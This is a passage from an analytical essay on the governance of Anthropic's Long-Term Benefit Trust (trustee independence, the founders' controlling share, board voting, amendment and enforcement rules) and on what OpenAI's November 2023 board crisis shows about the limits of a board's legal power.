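Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The change in its membership since 2023 supports this. In October 2026, no trustee was known mainly for research on AI safety, although Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise. However, Christiano was the only such researcher even at the start. A body that picks directors may also need technical knowledge less than good judgement about people and a willingness to disappoint powerful ones. Bernanke, for instance, ran an institution whose value depended on its independence from the politicians who had appointed its leaders. The lack of expertise matters more if a dispute depends on test results,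 because the trustees would then have to decide whether their directors had been right to believe the managers, and they would probably need outside help.

### How independent they are

The bar on trustees owning shares is the clearest protection. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, it said the trustees were independent of its management and investors and held no equity in the company. A trustee therefore gains nothing directly when a release raises the share price.

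But a job at Anthropic can be valuable too. Within nine months of joining the Trust, Cuéllar left it to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of this job influenced his actions as a trustee, and a company may reasonably want to hire someone it has seen at work. Still, any trustee who might like such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the managers who could offer it. A long waiting period before former trustees could work for the company would reduce this temptation.

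The company also has a say in who becomes a trustee. The trustees must consult its directors and chief executive about new appointments, and Zinner reports that they give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq, the stock exchange that lists Anthropic, normally expects such a committee to be independent of management, but it makes an exception for a “controlled company”, in which one holder can elect most of the directors. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust has that power. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exception to put Daniela Amodei, one of the managers the Trust oversees, on the committee.

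The trustees consult the company about appointments but don't need its consent, so they can appoint someone it dislikes. A trustee who annoys the managers needs only the other trustees' support to stay. But trustees serve one-year terms, so they need that support every year, and the group is small. When the Trust was down to three members in 2026, two of them could have chosen the next trustee.

The lawyers explained that Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They mentioned no such right for the public, although the trustees are supposed to consider people whom Anthropic's conduct affects. So a trustee who neglected the public interest would be less likely to face a lawsuit than one who neglected the investors.

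In early October 2026, the trust agreement was still private, and so was a voting agreement that the Trust appeared to be party to. loops suggested that the voting agreement might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it does, the trustees have less freedom than their formal powers suggest.

The public record contains no open disagreement between the trustees and Anthropic's managers. When Bahl and Robinson left, both praised the company's leaders in Anthropic's own announcement, which could reflect either satisfaction or politeness. The trustees may have changed decisions in private, or the managers may have avoided plans they knew the trustees would oppose. The trustees may also have deferred to the managers throughout. If the trustees appointed a director whom the chief executive had openly opposed, that would be much better evidence of their independence than any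 trustee's biography.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Trust kept its four seats, and the general stockholder vote fills the other three. The founders hold 50.1% of that vote through a single share of Class F stock. Class A shares, the ordinary kind that the public can buy, together carry the remaining 49.9%, so issuing more of them does not dilute the founders' vote.

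Seven founders decide how the Class F share votes: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, points out that Mann, whom Anthropic has often called a co-founder, has no part in that decision. The seven may also name ranked successors in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell who might replace a founder.

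The founders decide by majority, so any four of them can direct the share's votes. If they cannot produce a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, then 60% of the share's votes also count in favour and the proposal passes with 60% overall. When the founders are split, the Class A stockholders, who include the founders, therefore decide the outcome.

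The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Vonk (2026) observes in *Anthropic goes public* that this could happen in five years or in thirty. Ordinary stockholders would then control the general vote but could not quickly replace the three non-Trust directors. KSL reports that the board would at that point divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, an arrangement companies once commonly used to slow hostile takeovers.

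The founders can keep this control while giving away most of their wealth. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their shares. After those donations, if they sell nothing else, they will own about 2% of the company but still hold 50.1% of the general vote. This may make them better guardians, since less of their money will depend on each release. But owners with a small stake also lose less if they run the company badly, and they may care about winning for reasons other than money.

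### Protection from investors and power for founders

Supporters see the arrangement as protection from investor pressure. Zinner puts Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, a combined 28%, though neither company has a general vote. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter as an example of the danger. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner, he said, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Anthropic's directors may weigh other considerations because it is a public benefit corporation. The founders and the Trust together choose all the directors, so an investor who wants faster releases cannot appoint one.

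The Trust's power to choose directors limits the pressure investors can apply through votes, but it doesn't reduce Anthropic's financial obligations. Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Some of its investors are also suppliers with contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing or what happens if it misses a payment. There is no evidence that any of them has used these rights to press for a model release. But commitments this large give Anthropic a strong reason to keep selling new models, no matter who elects its directors.

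Critics see a concentration of power. Vonk writes that seven founders and a handful of trustees now decide what happens to a system millions of people rely on, and that only governments are left to oversee them from outside. Popular AI similarly says that a small group's views on safety and acceptable uses will shape Claude for years. Outside experts told ABC News that Anthropic also has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

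Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different conflicts. If outside investors want to rush a model and the founders do not, the Class F share and the Trust both protect the decision not to rush. If the founders want to rush it, investors can no longer outvote them, and the Trust's four seats are the main check left within the company. The listing also ended the outside investors' right to choose one director, Yasmin Razavi, whose seat the founders now control.

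This is a loss of independence, but a smaller loss for safety than it may appear, since investors often want a product sooner than managers do. Still, investors might fear lawsuits or damage to the company's reputation when founders are caught up in a race, and a director who answered to investors could have joined the Trust's directors in a close vote. Zinner is right that a majority of the general vote does not let the founders choose the whole board, but Mowshowitz still expects them to largely run Anthropic for as long as the share lasts.

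### What an empty seat does

Four seats out of seven is the smallest possible majority, so one absence among the four can leave a vote tied. According to loops, the charter in force in early October 2026 allowed the chief executive, if also a director, to break a tied vote. At that time, three of the Trust's four seats were filled. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi.

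Suppose the board votes on whether to halt a risky release. The directors the Trust chose want to halt it, and the others want to go ahead.

| Situation | Votes to halt | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | 4 | 3 | Release stops |
| One Trust seat empty | 3 | 3, plus the chief executive's casting vote | Release goes ahead |
| One Trust seat empty, chief executive excluded by a conflict of interest | 3 | 2 | Release stops |
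| All seats filled, one Trust director sides with the managers | 3 | 4 | Release goes ahead |

The vacancy turns a one-vote win for the Trust's side into a one-vote loss. Even without the casting vote, a tied motion to halt a release would fail and the managers could carry on, because Delaware's ordinary rule requires a majority of the directors present for a board to act. The casting vote matters more when managers need the board's approval for something new, such as issuing more stock to pay for a larger model. A tie would normally defeat that request, but with the casting vote the managers would win.

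Even with a full board, the Trust could fail to stop a release that the trustees think dangerous. If the three other directors vote against halting it, all four of the Trust's directors must vote to halt. If each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The trustees would therefore fail about a third of the time, even though they had chosen a majority of the board. They could replace a director who voted against halting, but perhaps not before the release.

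It is unconfirmed whether the Trust has filled the seat since October, or whether the casting vote survived the new charter that took effect with the listing. If the seat is still empty and the casting vote remains, the Trust controls a majority of the board's seats but cannot count on a majority of its votes. The trustees could normally fix this by electing a director, but Zinner reports that filling one of their four seats requires additional approval. If that is the empty seat, they cannot fill it alone.

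## Who can change or abolish the Trust

The Trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors only while the documents that give it this power stay unchanged. A rule is entrenched if it is harder to change than the organisation's ordinary rules, because changing it requires either a larger majority or the consent of someone who would otherwise have no say. Changing a Delaware company's charter ordinarily takes a proposal from the board and a majority of the votes. A clause that takes 85% of the votes to change is therefore entrenched, and so is one that takes a simple majority plus the trustees' agreement.

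The Trust depends on several documents. The charter creates the Class T stock, the trust agreement determines who the trustees are and what they must try to achieve, and other agreements give them information and resources. The Trust is only as secure as the document that is easiest to change. For instance, if managers could rewrite the trust agreement on their own, they could appoint the trustees themselves without changing the charter or taking away the Trust's four seats.

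### Three routes to an amendment

The lawyers who designed the Trust tried to prevent this. In their 2023 article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they explained that the same procedures apply to important changes in the charter, the trust agreement and the main agreements between the Trust and the company.

The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change together. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one without the stockholders, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the directors. If this route had stayed open, the trustees could have enlarged their own powers with the help of directors they had chosen. Readers of the blog post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* say the cut-off was November 2024, while Zinner says the Trust gained the right to elect a majority in February 2026. The route is now closed whichever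 date is correct.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also alter the Trust without asking the trustees. The lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions. They planned for the required supermajority to grow, because Anthropic would learn how well the Trust worked and because more powerful technology would make a firm commitment more important.

### The thresholds in the earlier charter

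In 2023, neither Anthropic nor its lawyers disclosed what majorities of stockholders were needed to change the Trust. The figures became public in 2024, when the blogger obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware. To change the charter's provisions on the Trust, stockholders had to reach the "Transfer Approval Threshold", through either a combination of separate majorities or one very large majority of all the votes. The required majorities rose in November 2025.

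| Who had to agree | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *Combined vote:* founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| *Combined vote:* Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| *Combined vote:* other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| *Or a single vote:* all stock with general voting rights | At least 75% | At least 85% |

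Preferred stock is the kind investors usually buy before a company goes public, and Series A was Anthropic's first large funding round. The Trust's own share did not count towards the single vote. The requirement for Series A holders became very slightly weaker in 2025, when exactly half of their stock became enough.

At least 75% of the board also had to approve. On a board of seven, that meant six directors, so any two could block a change. If the Trust had filled its four seats, at least three of the directors it had chosen had to support the change. The same requirements applied to changing the amendment clause, so nobody could lower the thresholds first and then change or abolish the Trust by a simple majority.

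### Who can block a change and who can force one

Suppose a company has the thresholds that applied from November 2025 and the following stockholders. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Share of votes | Can it block the single vote alone? | Can it block the combined vote alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Series A investors | 10% | No | Yes |
| One large later investor | 25% | Yes | Yes |
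| Other later investors, acting together | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Employees | 15% | No | No |

The single vote requires 85% of all outstanding votes, so anyone with more than 15% can block it. Not voting has the same effect as voting no. The employees have exactly 15%, so if they objected, the others could still reach the threshold, but only with every remaining vote.

Nobody can force a change alone, but the founders and the large investor can each protect the Trust permanently because each can block both methods. The Series A investors can block only the combined vote. The other groups hold 90% of the votes between them, so they can use the other method instead.

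The combined vote makes the Trust less secure than the 85% figure suggests. The vote could succeed with three quarters of the founders' stock, half of the Series A stock and three quarters of the later investors' stock, which together make up only 61.25% of all votes. Before November 2025, just over 42.5% of all votes would have met the charter's special threshold, less than the simple majority that Delaware requires for any ordinary amendment. Requiring separate majorities still protected the Trust, because the founders and the early investors could not outvote each other, but it did not require overwhelming support.

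Suppose that changing the Trust takes 85% of the votes. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% through their Class F share, so they could block any change, even if every other stockholder wanted to abolish the Trust. To make a change themselves, they would need the support of holders of another 34.9%, or about 70% of the remaining votes. In practice they would need somewhat less, because they own ordinary shares too. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the right to vote their shares.

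The 85% threshold therefore mainly stops the founders from acting alone. It does little to protect the Trust from outside investors, who could not win even a simple majority against the founders. The threshold helps only if enough other stockholders would refuse to side with the founders. Many investors would probably be glad to see the end of a body that might slow down releases, and the Trust would then lose its protection when founders and investors both wanted to move faster, which is the kind of conflict it was meant for. If the founders were evenly split, their shares' votes would follow those of ordinary stockholders, and a change with 85% support among ordinary stockholders could pass without majority support among the founders.

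### The board has to act first

Delaware's rule on charter amendments also protects the Trust. The board must adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable before the stockholders can vote on it, so the stockholders could not begin the process of abolishing Class T stock even if they all wanted to. The Trust's directors could refuse to propose the amendment, and the Trust could replace a director who seemed likely to support it. However, loyalty to the people who elected them would not be a good enough reason for those directors to refuse.

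A reader of the blog post raised this problem with the failsafe, asking how stockholders could call a vote against the Trust once it had chosen most of the board. The reader guessed that the bylaws, a company's rules for matters such as meetings, might let them. Stockholders can usually amend bylaws without the board, but bylaws cannot override the charter.

A failsafe in the trust agreement would avoid the difficulty, because the board-first rule applies only to charters. If a supermajority of stockholders could amend that agreement and replace the trustees, the new trustees could remove the Trust's directors and elect others. Those new directors would then propose the charter amendment, and the old ones would never vote on it. A charter that looks secure is therefore not enough to show that the Trust is secure.

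### The rule since the listing

loops read the charter in force in early October 2026 and found nothing in it that would let other stockholders override the Trust. The Class T share could become ordinary stock only if the Trust itself consented, along with a supermajority of several other classes. The 2024 post had pointed to something similar, a clause that seemed to stop Anthropic from weakening the Trust for as long as Class T stock existed, although its author found this reading so strange that it was probably a mistake. loops concluded that any means of dismantling the Trust had to be in the trust agreement.

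Three weeks later, Mowshowitz read the prospectus and concluded that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees joined them. This conflicts less with loops's reading than it seems to, because loops had read the charter from before the listing and expected Anthropic to amend it again, while the prospectus described the structure that would follow. An override in the trust agreement would also fit both readings and the lawyers' account from 2023.

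Other reports on the filing support the view that some override exists. Lichtenberg found that the Trust's power has no end date but can be amended. According to KSL, Anthropic has planned for the possibility that its Class T stock disappears or passes to someone not bound by the company's mission, to “preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change”. Directors would then still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but they might answer to someone with no interest in enforcing them.

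Mowshowitz is therefore probably right that founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. It is unconfirmed how large a majority of each group is required, whether ordinary stockholders must also agree, and whether the 85% alternative still exists. The old combined vote is very unlikely to have survived unchanged, because it depended on holders of preferred stock, and companies normally convert preferred stock into common stock when they go public.

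### The employees' votes

The employees vote through Class E stock, which Anthropic created for the listing. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that this stock would give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate questions. In its prospectus, Anthropic restricted the stock's votes to “certain limited matters”, barred the co-founders from holding it and gave it no economic rights. Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, they include the Trust's powers.

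Employees have some advantages in protecting the Trust. They know much more about the company's models than public stockholders do, and some of them joined because they cared about safety. The founders have no Class E votes, so they would have to persuade employees to change or abolish the Trust.

But managers decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss, so over several years they can change who the voters are. Many employees also own ordinary stock and would gain from a profitable release. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Employees' consent is most valuable if they can vote in secret and keep their votes after falling out with managers. Rijo reports that anyone who goes to work for a competitor loses their Class E stock. Some former employees may therefore keep theirs, since the rule would hardly be necessary if everyone lost the stock on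 leaving. Under the rule, a safety researcher who resigns in protest and joins another AI developer would lose their vote on the Trust's future.

### Publication of the trust agreement

The public could not check most of this during the Trust's first three years because the trust agreement was private. As late as October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the Trust's rules, even though the company was already trying to attract investors for its listing.

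Four days later, Anthropic appears to have published the agreement. Rijo counts 33 exhibits attached to the prospectus and lists "the trust and founder agreements" as the last two. The exhibits also include a stockholders' agreement, but it is unconfirmed whether this is the voting agreement that loops thought might restrict the Trust's choice of directors.

Publication makes the Trust somewhat harder to remove, even if it changes none of the rules, because reporters and employees can now compare any amendment with the original text.

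### Who can go to court

An amendment rule protects the Trust only if someone can enforce it. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, so Delaware lets the trust agreement name others who may enforce its terms. This agreement names the company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders. The Trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers, whose job is to keep the Trust under that state's law and courts.

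The trustees have a duty to make sure Anthropic pursues both profit and its mission. Stockholders could therefore sue if they thought the trustees had ignored profit altogether, but not just because they disliked the trustees' choice of directors. The Trust is also a stockholder, so it could presumably sue if Anthropic changed the charter without the required votes.

Under Delaware's corporation statute, stockholders can sue to enforce Anthropic's duty to balance profit against the public interest only if they together own at least 2% of its shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL said was expected, 2% of Anthropic would be worth about $30 billion. At the November 20 closing price of $88.91 reported by Zinner, $2 million buys about 22,500 shares. The listing therefore greatly reduced the stake stockholders need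 to sue, though it left ordinary stockholders with little power to outvote the founders.

A lawsuit would still be difficult to win. Directors meet the duty if they make an informed decision, have no conflict of interest and do not choose something that no sensible person would approve. A board that had read the safety tests and released the model anyway could probably satisfy a court.

Members of the public cannot bring either kind of case. Someone injured by one of Anthropic's models might sue for compensation, but could not make the directors give more weight to safety or make the trustees replace them. If Anthropic had set up the Trust as a charity, a state attorney general could normally have enforced it on the public's behalf. One reader of the 2024 post wondered why Anthropic had not done so, and whether the Trust would have failed to qualify as a charity.

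### Whether the Trust is powerless

In 2024, before the voting thresholds were known, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders might be able to overrule, change or end the Trust, and that outsiders couldn't tell how easily. Anthropic had described the required supermajorities only as “sufficiently large”. A supermajority may be easy to reach if a few close allies hold the votes, but almost impossible if the votes are spread among hundreds of investors. The post also suggested that stockholders might be able to control the trustees through their right to enforce the trust agreement.

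The same author then obtained the charter and became a little more confident in the Trust. Charter amendments need the support of 75% of the board, so the Trust would be well protected against them once it had chosen most of the directors, though perhaps not against changes through the trust agreement. Someone independent of Anthropic also told the author that the right to enforce the agreement was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, but the author had not verified this. After trying to work out who held which shares, the author tentatively called the threshold "super reasonable", but said that public information could not settle the question.

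The author had also asked how Anthropic could create or transfer voting power, and the listing showed why this mattered. A threshold set as a percentage of votes becomes much weaker if the company can issue a large block of new votes to one side. The earlier charter required only five calendar days' notice to the Trust before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with at least half of the total votes, which left very little time to understand a complicated deal and replace directors if necessary. The author would have preferred notice of any transfer above 2%, but did not know how much trouble this would cause the company.

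The argument for the failsafe is that trustees can also do their job badly. They choose their own successors, and no voter can remove them. A court can act against trustees who break the rules, but not against honest ones who keep electing incompetent directors. Without an override, Anthropic might have to keep such a board indefinitely. The founders and investors might also have refused to create the Trust if they had no way to correct it.

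This is a good reason to have some override, but it does not show that founders and employees should control it. Someone who badly wants to release a model will tend to see trustees who keep obstructing it as bad trustees, whether or not they are right about the danger. A large majority is useful evidence that the trustees have failed only if many of the voters have nothing to gain from removing them. A waiting period before the vote took effect would also stop anyone from using the vote to win an argument about next month's release, but it is unconfirmed whether the present rules include one.

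One reply to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said the board probably has less real power than Anthropic's leaders and employees. If so, the Trust could be ineffective even if stockholders never changed its rights. The directors it elected could vote to stop a release, and the staff could refuse to carry out the decision.

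## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023: legal power and practical power

OpenAI's directors faced this kind of resistance in November 2023. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday, and by Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

A body's legal power is what it is entitled to do, while its practical power is what it can do and make last when others resist. If Tern's board dismissed a popular chief executive and every engineer then resigned, the dismissal would be legally valid, but the board would have nobody left to carry out its next decision. A board's practical power therefore becomes clear only after opponents of a decision have done what they can to resist it.

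### What the directors were entitled to do

When OpenAI added a for-profit business in 2019, it put the nonprofit's board in control. OpenAI (2019) said the business's first legal duty was to OpenAI's published principles, and that investors and employees signed agreements accepting this even if they lost their entire stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

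The directors therefore had no duty to maximise investors' returns. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that their legal duty was to favour the public over investors. Investors could not vote the directors out either. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of the crisis, explains that a majority of the directors could add or remove board members, so the board answered only to itself. This is nearly right, but state officials also supervise nonprofits.

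Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board but did have a say in some "major decisions". The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit and found a 2019 memo that gave Microsoft approval rights over mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. The examples it gives do not include the choice of chief executive. Legally, OpenAI's board was a stronger check than Anthropic's Trust, because it could dismiss the chief executive itself in an afternoon.

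### From the dismissal to the return

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, the president and chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The three outsiders were the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so Sutskever and the three outsiders all had to agree. A year earlier the board had nine members, and the same four would have been a minority. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces part of a sworn deposition from October 2025, in which Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he had waited until most of the board was not “obviously friendly” with Altman.

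On Thursday, November 16, the four told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day. At noon on Friday they told Altman he was dismissed. OpenAI (2023) immediately announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, making it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chair, but the announcement said he would stay at the company and report to the new chief executive. He resigned within hours, and so did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft had learned of the dismissal only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

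By Saturday, many employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too. GeekWire's documents show that by 8:25 that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could hire them and were ready to file the papers on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares.

Over the weekend, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Anthropic was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended almost immediately. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive director, but the Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly disputed his account of the talks. Microsoft could presumably have blocked a merger if its approval rights from 2019 were still in force.

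On Sunday, talks about Altman's return failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, written during the crisis, notes that Shear had publicly said he wanted to slow AI progress significantly. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that his company was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

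On Monday, November 20, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The employees also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday, November 21. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat.

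| Period | Directors |
|---|---|
| Until November 17, 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| During the crisis | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After the agreement | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo |
| From March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

The old directors' legal power still gave them leverage in these negotiations. Only they could elect a new board, so Altman needed their consent. They obtained an outside review of the events, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat at first. But Altman rejoined the board less than four months later, after the review.

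Microsoft had no legal power over the choice of directors but still influenced it. While Altman negotiated, he texted its executives to ask which candidates they could accept. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*, which draws on the uncensored messages, reports that Nadella objected to two people because of their ties to competitors. He also suggested Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Microsoft's president called Summers too risky, but Summers still got a seat. Nadella later testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions. It had the legal right to do so, but at the time the directors were trying to stop most of OpenAI's staff from leaving for Microsoft.

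### Why the directors dismissed Altman

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the previous board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. They also found that the previous board's announcement had described its reasons accurately and that the dismissal was within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct “did not mandate removal”.

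The lawyers had far better access than any journalist, but there are reasons for caution. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, though Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes that OpenAI released only a summary; outsiders therefore cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. The finding that nothing compelled the board to dismiss Altman also does not settle whether it was right to do so, because a board may reasonably replace a chief executive it no longer believes, even if it could lawfully keep them.

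Fuller accounts came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018. He accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Toner's testimony was consistent with the review's main finding. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she said there was no single cause, but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

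Toner and McCauley testified that they learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this extremely concerning. Toner said it did not surprise her, but showed that the company had inadequate procedures for decisions affecting its mission. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a preview built on existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

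Sutskever gave the directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. In his deposition, he said that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He had not checked her claims with several of the people they concerned, and said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. One claim was about whether a new model had to go before OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed risky releases. Sutskever admitted he had not known whether the model went through the review or whether Altman had opposed it.

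Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Murati testified at the trial that Altman had been untruthful to her about whether a new model needed that group's review. This appears to be the episode in the memo, which Sutskever had known about only second-hand and Murati now described first-hand. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she also said he told different people opposite things. Altman denied acting dishonestly. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as saying there were “misunderstandings” and that he had not been trying to deceive the board.

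Many of these witnesses had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever both now run AI companies that compete for similar researchers. But Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever also had a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, which gave him a financial reason to protect the company. He still confirmed under oath that he had described a “consistent pattern of lying”. His testimony and Murati's are therefore hard to dismiss as attacks by competitors, though they do not prove each accusation.

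Some evidence suggests a struggle over who would control the board. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella mentioned possible “jealousies”. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes an accusation that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner to leave. If an ally of Altman's had replaced Toner, the votes against him would have fallen from four of six to three. The directors may have hurried because they expected to lose their majority.

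The court did not decide between these explanations, and it did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the directors. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on May 18, 2026, the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late. DW adds that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

The evidence best supports the view that the directors stopped believing what Altman told them. The review distinguished this loss of trust from concerns about safety, but the two overlap, because directors who distrust what managers tell them about safety tests cannot oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* also lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs that led to the dismissal. But there is no good evidence that the directors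 dismissed Altman to stop a particular dangerous model, so the crisis reveals little about how staff would respond to a board that did so.

### A company that could be emptied

The directors controlled a legal entity, but most of its value depended on employees who could resign whenever they liked. No clause in the nonprofit's rules could oblige 770 people to keep working for Shear. Normally they would have lost a great deal of money by leaving. Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion is about $32 million per employee, much of it presumably in shares that a new employer would not have to honour. Microsoft's offer to hire them removed much of that cost.

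It also made the threat easier to believe. A researcher who leaves alone gives up colleagues, computers and perhaps years of work. If the whole team moves together, each person loses much less, so each signature on the letter made it safer for the next person to sign. The letter may still overstate how many people would have left, because signing was easy and refusing could be awkward once nearly everyone had signed. The directors could not find out how many were bluffing without risking the company.

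Computing power could move as well, because Microsoft supplied it. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, according to GeekWire. Microsoft depended heavily on OpenAI but had made sure it could use the resulting technology, so employees who joined Microsoft would not have started from nothing. SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that the move might delay their work by only four to six months, while founding a new company would probably delay it by more than a year.

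The nonprofit had few resources of its own. Nadella said he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026. Directors who needed someone to check an accusation, explain the dismissal or run the business had to ask people who worked for the company, most of whom wanted Altman back. The directors chose Murati to steady the company, but she also wanted him to remain chief executive. Their only other leverage was their willingness to let the company fail.

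Toner seems to have considered this. According to Sutskever's testimony, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would contradict its mission, and Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That was a serious legal position, because the nonprofit existed to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity, and everyone with a stake in the business had accepted that they might lose it. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but did not think they existed then.

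Destroying OpenAI would not have stopped its work. Most of the researchers would probably have continued it at Microsoft, under a board that answers to ordinary stockholders. The directors would have kept their principles but lost any influence over the technology. When a company's staff and computers can easily move elsewhere, a threat to close it only sways people who care about that particular company.

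The staff's ability to leave also limits what a safety committee can do with a veto. Staff will probably wait if the committee blocks a model for a month, but if it blocks the project most of them joined to work on, a competitor can offer to let them finish it. They can then bypass the check without the difficulty of abolishing it.

### Whether a better-prepared board could have won

Shortly after the agreement, Fortune (2023) concluded that the money had won. A modest conclusion is that this board lost because it acted without convincing reasons, preparation or allies. Many people might go further and say that no such board can ever work, because a nonprofit board can govern a company only while investors and employees are content enough not to leave with everything valuable.

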